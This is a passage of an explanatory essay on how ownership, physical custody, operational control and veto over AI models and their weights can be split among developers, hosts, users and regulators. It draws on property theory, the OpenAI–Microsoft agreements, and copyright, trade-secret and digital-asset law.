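# Ownership, physical custody, operational control and veto as forms of command over AI

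## What does it mean to own, hold, run or block an AI system?

Command over an AI system is any power to decide what the system does or does not do. One party can hold all of it, or several can each hold a part. A company may own a model (title) while a second company keeps it on its servers (physical custody), a government department gives it its daily work (operational control), and a public authority has the right to forbid that work (veto). Lawyers, soldiers and political scientists had names for these powers long before AI, because command over ships, armies and companies can be divided in the same way. The problem is especially sharp with AI because the core of a modern system is a file that one firm can produce, another can store and a third can use without ever receiving it.

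### What there is to command

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units, with a number called a weight attached to each connection between them. During training, software feeds the network huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Copying the finished file of weights costs almost nothing by comparison.

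The chips and the data centres around them are called compute. Developers need compute to train a model and again every time anyone uses it, because the file of weights does nothing on its own. Someone has to load the file into the memory of suitable chips and run software that passes a user's text through the network and turns the result back into text. A model loaded this way is a running copy, and engineers call the work it does inference. One file can supply thousands of running copies at once. An order to "switch off the model" is therefore ambiguous, because shutting down a running copy leaves the file intact, and deleting the file leaves any duplicates of it intact.

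People can shape what a running copy does through a system prompt or fine-tuning. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the party running an application places ahead of whatever the user types. A bank might use one to tell its chatbot to discuss only the bank's own accounts. Changing a system prompt takes a minute and leaves the weights as they were. Fine-tuning alters the weights by training a finished model further on extra data, such as a large set of X-ray images. Only a party that has the weights, or that can get their holder to do the work, can fine-tune a model.

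Most users never receive the file containing a model's weights. They reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another over the internet and get answers back. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, uses ChatGPT as an example in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026). The app sends a user's question to the model through an API, and the answer returns the same way. The USCC calls a model closed if people can reach it only through an API or the developer's own interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, usually under a licence.

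GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. The surrounding software matters to command because it determines what the model's output can affect. *Responsibility follows control* (2026), by Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, gives the example of a coding assistant. The model can generate a command that would alter a database, but whether the command runs depends on the tools and permissions that people gave the assistant.

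### Four powers over one car

A leasing firm buys a car and hands it to a nurse for three years. In the second year the gearbox fails and the car spends a week in a garage.

Title is a legally recognised claim to own something, and the leasing firm holds it. The firm can sell the car, set a mileage limit in the lease and sue if the nurse stops paying. It cannot steer the car and usually does not know where it is. Owners enforce title against other people through courts and bailiffs, so its force depends on how willing they are to act.

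Physical custody is actual possession, with or without title. If a car is in a garage for a week of repairs, the garage has custody of it that week. The mechanic has no right to take the car on a trip, but he has the keys and could. A thief who took the car would also have custody of it.

Operational control is the day-to-day power to direct something in use. For an AI model, it means giving a running copy its tasks, settings and permissions. The nurse has operational control of the car because she picks the route and speed, within limits that other people set. She loses that control while the garage has the car.

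Veto is the power to prevent or halt something without the power to direct what happens instead. A licensing authority can take away a driver's licence, but it cannot make her drive to Leeds. It also cannot physically stop her from driving, so it needs the police if she ignores the ban.

Buytaert also compares AI rules to the rules for cars. Governments set safety standards for manufacturers and separately require drivers to pass a test. He wants AI law to work the same way, with each duty falling on whoever controls the relevant decision. His proposal depends on knowing who controls which decision, which takes some work to establish for AI.

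### One model, four parties

In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a model and owns the rights in its weights, assuming for now that courts would recognise such rights. The weights are stored in the data centre of another firm, the host, which owns the machines and so has custody of the model. An agriculture ministry uses the model through an API to check farmers' subsidy claims. A regulator can forbid uses of AI that it finds unsafe or unlawful.

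| Party | Can do alone | Cannot do alone | Needs from the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer (title to the weights) | License the model to new customers or refuse them; train a successor; sue over a breach of terms | Reach into the host's machines; set the ministry's daily tasks | The host to load, update or delete copies; the ministry to pay and to keep to the licence |
| Host (custody of the weights, title to the servers) | Cut the power; delete or duplicate the file; close the ministry's account | Lawfully sell the model or put it to its own use; decide how the ministry handles claims | A licence from the developer; fees from the ministry |
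| Ministry (operational control) | Write the system prompt; choose the tasks; connect its databases; decide which steps an official must approve | Take the weights elsewhere; fine-tune without help; keep the service alive if the host stops it | Running copies from the host; permission from the developer; no prohibition from the regulator |
| Regulator (veto) | Forbid a use; refuse or withdraw an approval; impose a fine | Set the model a task; improve it; stop a running copy with its own hands | Information about what the system does; somebody with access to carry out the order |

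Companies already routinely host AI models developed by others. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS says its Bedrock team owns and operates a separate deployment account for each model provider in each region, copies the provider's software into that account, and gives the provider no access to it. So a company can hold every legal right to a model without being able to log in to the machine on which customers use it.

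Custody also brings a veto. In its customer page *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves the power to suspend a customer's access to any model on the service as part of its checks for misuse. No legislature gave the host in the imagined case any authority over farm subsidies, yet it could stop the ministry's work in an afternoon. If it did so without cause, it would probably face a claim for breach of contract, but the ministry would be without its service while it argued the claim.

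The regulator is in nearly the opposite position, with the authority to prohibit a system's use but no direct means of shutting it off. A similar case arose in June 2026 with Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company publicly disagreed with the order but complied the same day. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), by Tsiporah Fried of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, explains that Anthropic could not filter its customers by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody, including the American customers the order did not bar.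 Anthropic is the main source for what the order contained, and it wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. There is little dispute, however, that the government imposed the ban and the company had to carry it out.

### Why people run the four together

Most things are owned, kept and operated by the same person. Someone who drives her own car out of her own garage has title, custody and operational control, and thinks of them together as "my car". AI firms look similar from the outside. With a closed model, as Buytaert describes it, the provider typically keeps the weights private, controls access and decides when to update the service. The customer sees one company and one login, even if that company rents its data centre from another. With open weights, the division of roles is visible. One organisation trains the model, a repository such as Hugging Face distributes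 the file, another team may fine-tune it, and a product builder connects it to data and users.

The terms in use add to the confusion. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting it and halting it. That definition suits safety engineers, who want to be able to do both, but it applies the same word to the ministry and the regulator. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on how regions can run AI on their own terms, equates sovereignty with operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make decisions, validate them and act. By those abilities alone, the agriculture ministry would count as sovereign until the host closed its account. The paper also requires that there be no excessive reliance on outsiders, a condition that takes the developer and the host into account.

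Governments that want "sovereign" AI can also mistake a server's location for command over it. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites empirical studies in which location or policy made a country's control look greater than it was, because real autonomy also depended on who owned and supplied the equipment and where the computing power physically stood. For example, a firm in Seattle may own a data centre outside Lyon. This would not surprise property theorists, who have long divided ownership into separate rights, but most budget ministers and voters do not think of ownership that way.

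### Stopping and steering

Veto and operational control are different kinds of power, though of the four powers they are the easiest to mistake for stronger and weaker versions of one thing. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu distinguished the power of resolving, the right to ordain something or amend what others have ordained, from the power of rejecting, the right to annul another's decision. The distinction appears in the book of *The Spirit of the Laws* titled *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, which gives the tribunes of ancient Rome as holders of the second power. Montesquieu added that when the holder of a veto approves something, he is in effect declaring that he will not use his veto this time. On this view, a regulator that approves the ministry's system has not directed anything, only declined to block it.

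Competition lawyers treat a veto as a form of control in its own right. Under its merger rules, the European Commission (2008) recognises "negative sole control", where one shareholder alone can veto a company's strategic decisions but cannot impose any. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, contrasts this with positive control, where a shareholder can take the decisions itself. The Commission does not count powers that a government uses as a public authority to protect the public interest as control, unless they aim at decisive influence over the firm or produce it. A veto that would give an investor control can therefore count as ordinary regulation when a government holds it.

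Enough vetoes can partly steer an AI system. A regulator that rejects every version of the subsidy checker except one has in effect chosen that one. But somebody else still has to build the acceptable version and offer it, and the regulator can't use a veto to make them do so.

A veto can, however, give its holder a share in directing the system. The US Commerce Department lifted its controls on the two Anthropic models on 30 June, eighteen days after the order, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* ties the decision to a set of security commitments from the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote, as Fortune (2026) reported, that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. The order itself had only blocked the models, but Anthropic wanted its product back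 and agreed to terms that gave the government influence over its future conduct.

Private companies can also hold vetoes. A customer may see the limits in a developer's licence as a veto. A dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude led Fried to ask whether a company should have "a de facto veto over state action".

The four imagined parties could disagree. The regulator forbids the ministry to reject farmers' claims by machine. The minister wants to keep the system running because payments are due on Friday. The developer, worried about its reputation, wants the model withdrawn altogether. The duty manager at the data centre has a letter from each of them and physical access to the servers. Whose wishes prevail when title, custody, operational control and veto belong to different parties?

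## How does property theory divide up ownership?

Each of the four parties in the farm-subsidy dispute would claim to be entitled to get its way, and lawyers have argued for more than a century about how such entitlements relate to ownership. The usual view in American law schools is that ownership is a bundle of separate entitlements that an owner can divide among different people. Critics think ownership is essentially a single right, the right to keep others away from a thing. Both camps developed their views with land, watches and parked cars in mind, and both views are hard to apply to a file that thousands of people can hold at once.

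### Rights, privileges, powers and immunities

The bundle view owes most to Wesley Hohfeld, a law professor who wanted American judges to use clearer language. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) criticised them for using "property" to mean sometimes a thing, such as a field, and sometimes a person's legal interest in it, and for switching between the two meanings within an argument. In his view, a landowner and a neighbour with a right of way across the land both have a set of legal relations with other people, but the landowner has many more. Later writers called such a set a bundle, and each relation a stick that its holder could transfer separately.

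Hohfeld sorted legal relations into four types, each with a counterpart held by the other party. If a farmer has a right (Hohfeld also suggested "claim") that her neighbour stay off her field, the neighbour has a duty to stay off. If she has a privilege of walking there herself, she has no duty to keep away, and the neighbour has what Hohfeld called a "no-right". A power is the ability to change legal relations by one's own choice. The farmer has a power to sell the field, and anyone whose legal position she can change by selling it has a liability. An immunity is freedom from someone else's power. The neighbour cannot sell her field, so she has an immunity and he has a disability.

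People most often confuse rights with privileges. Hohfeld illustrated the difference with a shrimp salad whose owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but do not agree to leave him alone while he tries. The man has a privilege to eat the salad but no right to, so he wrongs nobody if he eats it, and an owner who holds the dish so tightly that he can't get at the food does not wrong him.

Many AI customers are in that man's position. A licence makes it lawful for them to use a model but doesn't by itself oblige the provider to keep the model available, and where the terms let the provider suspend an account at its discretion, the customer has little ground to sue. The regulator in the farm-subsidy case has a power, because it can issue a ban that turns the ministry's privilege of using the model into a duty not to use it. If the law instead made the regulator's approval irrevocable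 for five years, the ministry would have an immunity for that time.

In a second article, published in 1917, Hohfeld turned to rights that hold against the whole world. He argued that a landowner's right to keep strangers out is really an enormous number of similar rights, one against each stranger. On this account, property consists entirely of relations between people, not between people and land, a claim his critics later attacked.

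### Eleven incidents and five rights

Hohfeld described the types of entitlement but did not list what an owner normally has. In his essay *Ownership* (1961), the Oxford legal philosopher Tony Honoré listed eleven "incidents" that go with owning something outright in a mature legal system.

Five of Honoré's eleven incidents of ownership are ways of enjoying a thing. The right to possess is exclusive physical control of it, the right to use is personal use, and the right to manage is deciding who else may use it and how. The right to the income covers rent and fees, and the right to the capital covers selling the thing, using it up or destroying it. Three more incidents make the owner's position last. The right to security protects her against expropriation, transmissibility lets her pass the thing to her heirs, and the absence of a term means her ownership has no end date. Two others are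 burdens. Owners must not use the thing to harm others, and creditors can have it seized to pay a debt (liability to execution). The last incident is ownership's residuary character, which means that when a lease or other lesser interest ends, whatever it covered goes back to the owner.

Honoré thought someone could own a thing without holding every incident of ownership. A firm that leases a car to a nurse for three years gives up possession and use for that time but still owns the car, largely because the car returns to it when the lease ends.

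Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, political scientists who studied fisheries and other shared resources, used a shorter list of five rights in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992). Access is the right to enter, and withdrawal is the right to take something out, such as fish. Management is the right to set rules of use and make improvements. Exclusion is the right to decide who gets access, and alienation is the right to sell or lease the management and exclusion rights. Someone with access and withdrawal is an "authorised user". A "claimant" also has management, a "proprietor" has those three rights and exclusion, and an "owner" has all five.

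Their ladder fits closed AI models fairly well. Access is reaching the model through an API, withdrawal is obtaining its answers, management includes fine-tuning, and exclusion is refusing someone an account. Most people who use ChatGPT are authorised users. The agriculture ministry is somewhere between an authorised user and a claimant, since it writes the system prompt but cannot alter the weights.

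### Who decides what the contract left out

Lists like these work best when the parties have settled who has what. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart considered what happens when they haven't. Contracts are incomplete, they observed, because nobody can foresee every case or write it down at a reasonable cost, so somebody still has to decide the cases left over. Grossman and Hart called the right to decide those cases residual control and treated it as the essence of ownership.

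Residual control matters because it changes what people are willing to invest. Suppose a hospital could spend £6 million preparing its records for one developer's model. The work would create £10 million of value for the two together, and none with any other model. Their contract doesn't cover whether the developer may retire the model. If the developer has the right to decide, it can threaten to retire the model once the hospital has spent the money. If they then split the £10 million evenly, the hospital gets £5 million, less than it spent. A hospital that expects this won't invest.

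Suppose the hospital has the right to keep the existing version running, and could earn £8 million that way without the developer's cooperation. The two sides then split only the remaining £2 million evenly, so the hospital ends up with £9 million and goes ahead. But the developer's share falls from £5 million to £1 million, so it has less reason to spend money on improving the model for hospitals. Grossman and Hart argued that giving one side residual control strengthens its incentives and weakens the other side's, so the better owner is the one whose investment matters more.

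One of their examples was an insurance agent's client list. Some insurers own the list and others let the agent own it, and the owner decides who may approach the clients when the agent and insurer stop working together. Although the list is information and easy to copy, its ownership still affects how hard each side works.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) apply this reasoning to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as comparing flights and booking one. A user may want an agent to do something she can do by hand in her own account, but the platform that runs the account may refuse to deal with machines. Zhang and Xu define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use privileges she already has. She can revoke the right at any time, and the agent acts in her name and cannot do more than she could. The right covers only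 how she uses the account and gives her no claim to the platform's servers or data.

The platform's refusal is a veto, and Zhang and Xu treat it as residual control over a question that most account terms were not written to address. They assume that the user, the agent's provider and the platform divide the gains by the Shapley rule, under which each party gets the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join. To illustrate the veto's value with numbers that are not theirs, suppose the three can create a surplus of 12 together and no smaller group can create any. Each then gets 4. If the law protects delegation, so that the user and the agent's provider can earn 6 without the platform's cooperation, the same rule gives those two 5 each and the platform 2.

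With the veto in place, user and provider invest less in the arrangement, because the platform can take part of the return after they have spent the money. If the veto were abolished, the provider would spend too little on safety, because it bears only part of the damage when its agent leaks other people's messages or overloads the system. Zhang and Xu propose a compromise called "certified delegation". A platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met checkable standards, such as keeping auditable records and limiting how fast it sends requests, but it could still refuse agents that did not meet them.

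Zhang and Xu expect the right balance to vary. In online shopping, where Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity are in dispute, an agent mostly saves the buyer time. In a messaging service such as WeChat, which is in dispute with the AI assistant Doubao, an agent also handles other people's messages, so the case for platform control is stronger. The result is theoretical, and they say their simulations are not estimates of any real dispute. Certification would also move some residual control to whoever writes the standard and decides which agents meet it. An agent that needs many platforms' consent for one errand faces a further problem, which property lawyers call an anticommons.

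### The right to keep people out

James Penner, a legal philosopher, thinks the bundle of rights is a poor description of property. In *The Idea of Property in Law* (1997) he imagines someone walking through a car park. She knows she must leave the cars alone. She doesn't know who owns them, which are leased or whether any changed owners that morning, and none of this affects what she has to do. On Hohfeld's account she owes a separate duty to each owner, but Penner thinks it more accurate to say she has one duty, which concerns the cars.

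Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith, two American property scholars, made an economic argument for a related view in *What Happened to Property in Law and Economics?* (2001). A contract can be complicated because the people who signed it have read it. Property also binds strangers, who have read nothing, so its basic rule has to be as simple as "keep off unless the owner agrees". In an earlier article, *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000), they imagined a watch owner selling someone ownership of the watch for Mondays only. If the law allowed this, every later buyer of any watch would have to check for Monday rights. Merrill and Smith think this is why courts recognise only a short list of property forms.

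An owner who can exclude everyone can also let people in on her own terms. On this view, most of Honoré's incidents therefore follow from exclusion and don't need to be listed separately.

Bundle theorists accept that exclusion matters. Stephen Munzer, who defended the older bundle view in *A Bundle Theorist Holds On to His Collection of Sticks* (2011), is among those who think exclusion cannot fully explain ownership. A landlord and a tenant can both keep strangers out of a flat, so telling them apart requires asking who collects the rent, who may sell and who gets the flat when the lease ends. Co-owners cannot exclude each other. The short list of property forms limits which bundles people can make, but each form can still be a bundle.

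For AI, the two views seem to apply to different questions. A stranger who comes across a developer's private file needs to know only that it belongs to somebody else. The developer, the host and the ministry already have permission to be involved, and they disagree about who holds which right in the bundle.

### Servers fit the list and weights do not

Servers are the sort of thing Honoré had in mind. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the American securities regulator, lists servers, network equipment and software at a cost of $215.9 billion, up from $132.8 billion a year before. Accountants spread that cost over the equipment's working life, much as they would for a fleet of lorries. The table applies the eleven incidents to servers and then to weights. It assumes that courts would recognise property in weights, which is unsettled.

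| Incident | Servers | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possess | One party holds a machine at a time and can lock the door | Many parties can each hold a complete copy |
| Use | One customer's job takes up chips that another customer then cannot use | Any number of holders can run the model at once, if each has compute |
| Manage | The owner assigns machines and sets hours | The owner can set terms, and can enforce them easily only while it controls the file |
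| Income | The owner charges rent by the hour | The owner charges for access, until somebody else offers the same model for less |
| Capital | The owner can sell or scrap the machine | The seller may keep a copy, and deleting one file leaves the others |
| Security | Expropriation means taking the machine, and the owner notices | A thief or a state can take a copy and leave the original in place |
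| Transmissibility | The machine passes to a successor firm | The rights can pass, but copies may stay with the old firm's partners |
| Absence of term | Title has no end date, though the machine wears out | The file does not wear out, though some legal protections for it could expire |
| No harmful use | The owner must not let the machine cause a fire | The same duty can bind the owner, but not unknown holders of copies |
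| Liability to execution | Bailiffs can remove and auction the machine | A buyer at auction cannot be sure of getting the only copy |
| Residuary character | When the rental ends, the owner has the whole machine again | When the licence ends, the permission lapses and the copy stays where it is |

Nearly every misfit in the right-hand column arises because copying a file, unlike using a server, leaves no less of it for others. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies a distinction from Ostrom's later work on shared knowledge. Copying a set of weights does not diminish it, but storing it, documenting it and defending its licence all use up labour and equipment. He argues that communities could therefore govern weights as a commons, under rules they make themselves. The distinction also helps explain why a firm can treat the machinery around a model as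 ordinary property even when the model itself is harder to classify.

Garrido-Merchán adds that developers govern their models through technical design as well as licences. Keeping a model closed gives the developer back many of the rights in the table, because it can then manage the model, charge for it and cut off access, much as it could with a machine. The API gives the developer control that legal title alone could not, but this control doesn't extend to parties that need their own copy of the model, such as a host.

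### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest early backer, have divided up one family of models by contract since 2019. OpenAI published summaries of a new agreement on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and of an amendment on 27 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Several terms in the earlier agreement depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined stage at which AI would match people at most kinds of work.

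| Question | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may use the models? | Microsoft, through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Microsoft, through 2032, without exclusivity |
| Who may use the confidential research methods? | Microsoft, through 2030 or until a panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first | Not in OpenAI's summary |
| Who may host? | Microsoft's Azure cloud alone for API products until AGI, except for US national security customers; any cloud for other products | Any cloud, with products shipping first on Azure in most cases |
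| Who may license the models to others? | OpenAI may publish open-weight models that meet capability criteria, and develop some products with third parties | OpenAI, since Microsoft's licence no longer shuts others out |
| Who may sell? | OpenAI, and Microsoft with exclusive rights | OpenAI through any cloud, and Microsoft |
| Who gets income from sales? | OpenAI pays Microsoft a share until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |

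Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's research methods, including models meant only for internal use, could end early. Model weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning them, did not count as research methods, and Microsoft kept its rights in them. A finding that AGI had arrived would therefore have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's newest methods but not to the models.

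OpenAI had what Hohfeld called a power. By declaring AGI, it could set in motion the end of Microsoft's exclusivity, revenue share and research rights, and Microsoft had the corresponding liability. The October agreement made the declaration subject to an independent panel of experts. As in Grossman and Hart's theory, neither company could write a complete definition of AGI in advance, so the value lay in the right to decide. The April amendment removed the revenue share from this dispute by making the payments independent of technical progress.

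In April, Microsoft lost the right to keep rival clouds away from OpenAI's API. On Schlager and Ostrom's ladder, it went from being close to a proprietor to being a claimant, which may use the models and build on them but cannot exclude others. Microsoft told investors on its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to lower its costs. A bundle theorist would say that Microsoft gave up one right and kept several. Merrill, Smith or Penner would say that it gave up the right that made its position resemble property, and now has a long-term permission.

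Investors were not greatly alarmed, and The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* put the fall in Microsoft's shares at about 3%. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reading of a regulatory filing, reports that Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter ending in September, almost 11% of its sales. This is weak evidence that a licence can be lucrative without exclusivity, because Microsoft did not say how much of the money was revenue share and how much was rent for its servers, and OpenAI had promised in the October agreement to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

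Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, about 27% after the October restructuring and 24% by September 2026 according to Infobae. Those shares are an interest in the company and do not by themselves permit Microsoft to run a model. The licence permits that, and OpenAI does not make the licence depend on the shareholding in either summary.

### Entitlement and enforcement

Hohfeld distinguished legal power from the physical capacity to do something, and the lists that he and his successors drew up cover only legal relations. Unless the companies extend Microsoft's licence, it will run out after 2032, and Microsoft will then have a duty to stop using OpenAI's models and OpenAI will have a right that it stop. To enforce that right, OpenAI would have to find out whether any copies remained on Microsoft's machines and, if Microsoft resisted, get a court to act. OpenAI's public summaries of the contract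 do not cover inspection or deletion, though the full contract may.

Schlager and Ostrom took some account of practice by distinguishing rights that a government recognises from rights that a resource's users establish among themselves, as lobster fishers in Maine did when they defended their harbour's waters against outsiders. But even the fishers' arrangement was a rule that people in the area more or less accepted. A thief can run a stolen model without any right that others accept. Jesse Ribot and Nancy Peluso's work on access to natural resources fits this case better, because it starts from the ability to benefit from a thing and treats rights as only one source of that ability. After the theft, the developer would still have every incident in Honoré's list, to the extent that a court accepted that it owned the weights in the first place.

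## Can anyone legally own model weights?

By mid-2026 no American court had ruled directly that a developer has copyright in its model weights, and developers relied mostly on secrecy and contracts to protect them. These give a developer a good case against an employee who leaves with the file, but very little against strangers who download it from a public website. Songwriters and photographers have meanwhile gone to court arguing that they have rights over models trained on their work.

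### Copyright needs an author

Copyright would be the most useful right for a developer, because it binds people who never signed anything. But it protects only original expression by a human author. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, challenged that rule by naming his machine as the sole author of a picture. The US Copyright Office refused to register it, and the courts upheld the refusal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026).

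Lawyers at Sidley Austin apply the rule to weights in the US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). They think weights are unlikely to qualify, because training generates the numbers and no human writes them. Thaler's case doesn't quite settle the matter, because he claimed no human contribution to his picture, and no AI company would claim that about its weights. Engineers choose the training data, the network's layout, when to stop training and many other settings. According to *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, this much control might be enough to make them authors.

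Copyright in weights is hard to claim because no engineer picks the individual numbers or could explain what most of them do. A photographer doesn't place each grain of an image either, but she keeps the picture for its appearance. Engineers keep a set of weights because the model performs well, and copyright does not protect how well something works. In a 2010 case about software interfaces, the EU's Court of Justice held that an expression is not original if its technical function dictates it. The Wolters Kluwer post treats this as the hardest obstacle to copyright in weights.

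The functional nature of weights may be less of an obstacle to copyright than it looks, because function does not dictate the particular numbers. Engineers who train the same network twice from different random starting points get two different files that perform about equally well. But the differences come from chance, which, like Thaler's machine, cannot be an author.

A developer might have a stronger copyright claim to model weights in Britain than in the United States. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create a computer-generated work as its author, and American law has no such rule. A British court would still have to accept a file of numbers as an original literary work, and the government has consulted on abolishing section 9(3).

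Companies sometimes assert copyright in weights without waiting for a ruling. In March 2023, after its LLaMA model leaked, Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice against a program that downloaded the model. The programmer disputed the claim.

### Patents and the EU database right

A US patent must cover a process, a machine, a manufactured article or a composition of matter, and a list of numbers is none of these. In *Digitech v Electronics for Imaging* (2014), a US appeals court rejected a patent claim on a set of data describing how a device renders colour. The Sidley Austin lawyers think a patent claim on weights alone would fail for the same reason.

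A developer can patent a training method if it improves how the computer or the model works, but the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit has held that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not enough. The developer must also publish the method in enough detail for others to repeat it, and the patent may not cover the resulting weights. In *Bayer v Housey* (2003), the same court held that the American ban on importing the products of a patented process covers physical goods and not information. Someone could therefore probably run the patented training abroad and bring the weights into the United States without infringing the patent.

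The EU has a separate database right that does not depend on originality. A maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. The maker has to be based in the EU, so Mistral in Paris could try to claim the right but OpenAI in San Francisco could not.

Under the 1996 directive that created the right, a database is a collection of independent items, arranged systematically and individually accessible. Weights are individually accessible, since a computer can find any one of them in a file. In a 2015 case about maps, the Court of Justice took a broad view of what counts as an independent item, asking whether the extracted material has value for third parties interested in it. The Wolters Kluwer post concludes that weights could qualify. A 2004 ruling weighs against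 this, because it requires that items keep their value when separated. A walker can use the grid reference of one church from a map, but it is hard to imagine a use for one weight from a model.

The investment requirement is even harder to meet. The British Horseracing Board spent heavily on drawing up lists of races, but in 2004 the Court of Justice held that this spending didn't count because the board was creating the data, not collecting it. Training seems to create weights in the same way. The post argues that weights represent information already present in the training data, so training collects or presents that information. This stretches the meaning of both words considerably, and the post cites no ruling that accepts the argument for weights. If a court accepted it, a developer could claim a new 15-year term after substantial retraining and could object to fine-tuned versions that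 kept much of the original file.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law fits weights best because it does not require an author, an inventor or a particular kind of content. Information qualifies if it is not generally known or easy to find out, it has economic value for that reason, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A closed model easily meets the first two conditions. For the third, the Sidley Austin lawyers list measures such as encryption, tiered access, monitoring for attempts to extract the model, and confidentiality agreements.

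Trade secret protection for weights depends unusually heavily on physical custody. If a nurse leaves a leased car unlocked and someone steals it, the leasing firm still owns the car. But a developer that leaves its weights on an unprotected server may lose both the file and its legal claim to it. For the same reason, a developer that stores its weights with a host has to bind the host to secrecy.

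While the weights remain secret, the developer can sue anyone who takes them by theft, bribery or breach of confidence, and anyone who acquires them knowing, or having reason to know, that they were taken that way. A developer that releases its weights permanently gives up trade secret protection, though the licence may still have some effect. If a thief publishes them, the developer can pursue the thief, but once the file is common knowledge it can no longer enforce the secret against everyone else.

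Trade secret law also leaves rivals free to develop the same thing independently or to reverse-engineer it from a product they obtained honestly. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* applies this to models, whose behaviour anyone can observe through an API and, with enough effort, partly reconstruct in a competing system. One version of this is distillation, which means training another model on a strong model's answers. The rival never has access to the weights, so the developer's most obvious claim is for breach of its terms of service.

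American courts treat trade secrets as property for some purposes. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a chemical company objected to the US government's use and disclosure of pesticide data it had submitted to get its products approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets recognised under state law are property, so the government could owe compensation where it had promised confidentiality and broken that promise. The Court did not stop the government from using the data. An AI developer whose weights were taken by a government department might likewise hope for compensation but not the return of its secret.

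### Could weights be a digital asset?

English lawyers traditionally divided personal property into things a person can physically possess and rights she can enforce by suing, such as debts. Bitcoin fits neither class. Under the only operative provision of the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither class. Parliament left the courts to decide which things qualify.

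The Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, stressed whether a thing is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it prevents another's. Someone who has sent a bitcoin to a friend cannot spend it again, because the network will reject the second payment. But someone who sends a friend a file of weights can keep a copy and go on using it.

The Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026 includes rivalrousness in its definition of a digital asset and presumes that a person with exclusive control of a digital asset owns it. That makes sense for bitcoin, where whoever has the private key is usually the owner. The result would be odd for weights if each copy were a separate asset. A thief with a copy on her own laptop has exclusive control of that copy, so the law would presume she owned it and the developer would have to prove otherwise.

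The American rules are in Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that most states have adopted. Article 12 covers "controllable electronic records". To control one, a person must be able to enjoy substantially all its benefit, have the exclusive power to keep others from doing so and to transfer control, and be able to identify herself as the holder of these powers. A buyer who takes control in good faith, for value and without notice of a rival claim gets the record free of that claim. Other law determines who had rights in the record to begin with.

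A developer could argue that its weights meet these tests while it has the only copy, encrypted under a single key. Nobody else can use the file, much as nobody else can spend the developer's bitcoin. But this exclusivity comes from secrecy, and nothing in the file or the system that stores it prevents a second copy from working. Weights therefore probably fail under the Scottish definition and Article 12, and English courts would have to depart from the Law Commission's reasoning to accept them.

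A company could create a rivalrous token that entitles its holder to use a model, but the holder would then own the token and a claim against the company, not the weights. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes public registration of AI systems as legal objects, each tied to an identified person. A register could name one owner even though many copies exist, as patent registers do for inventions that many factories can use. Such an entry would need legislation to bind third parties.

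### Other people's work inside the weights

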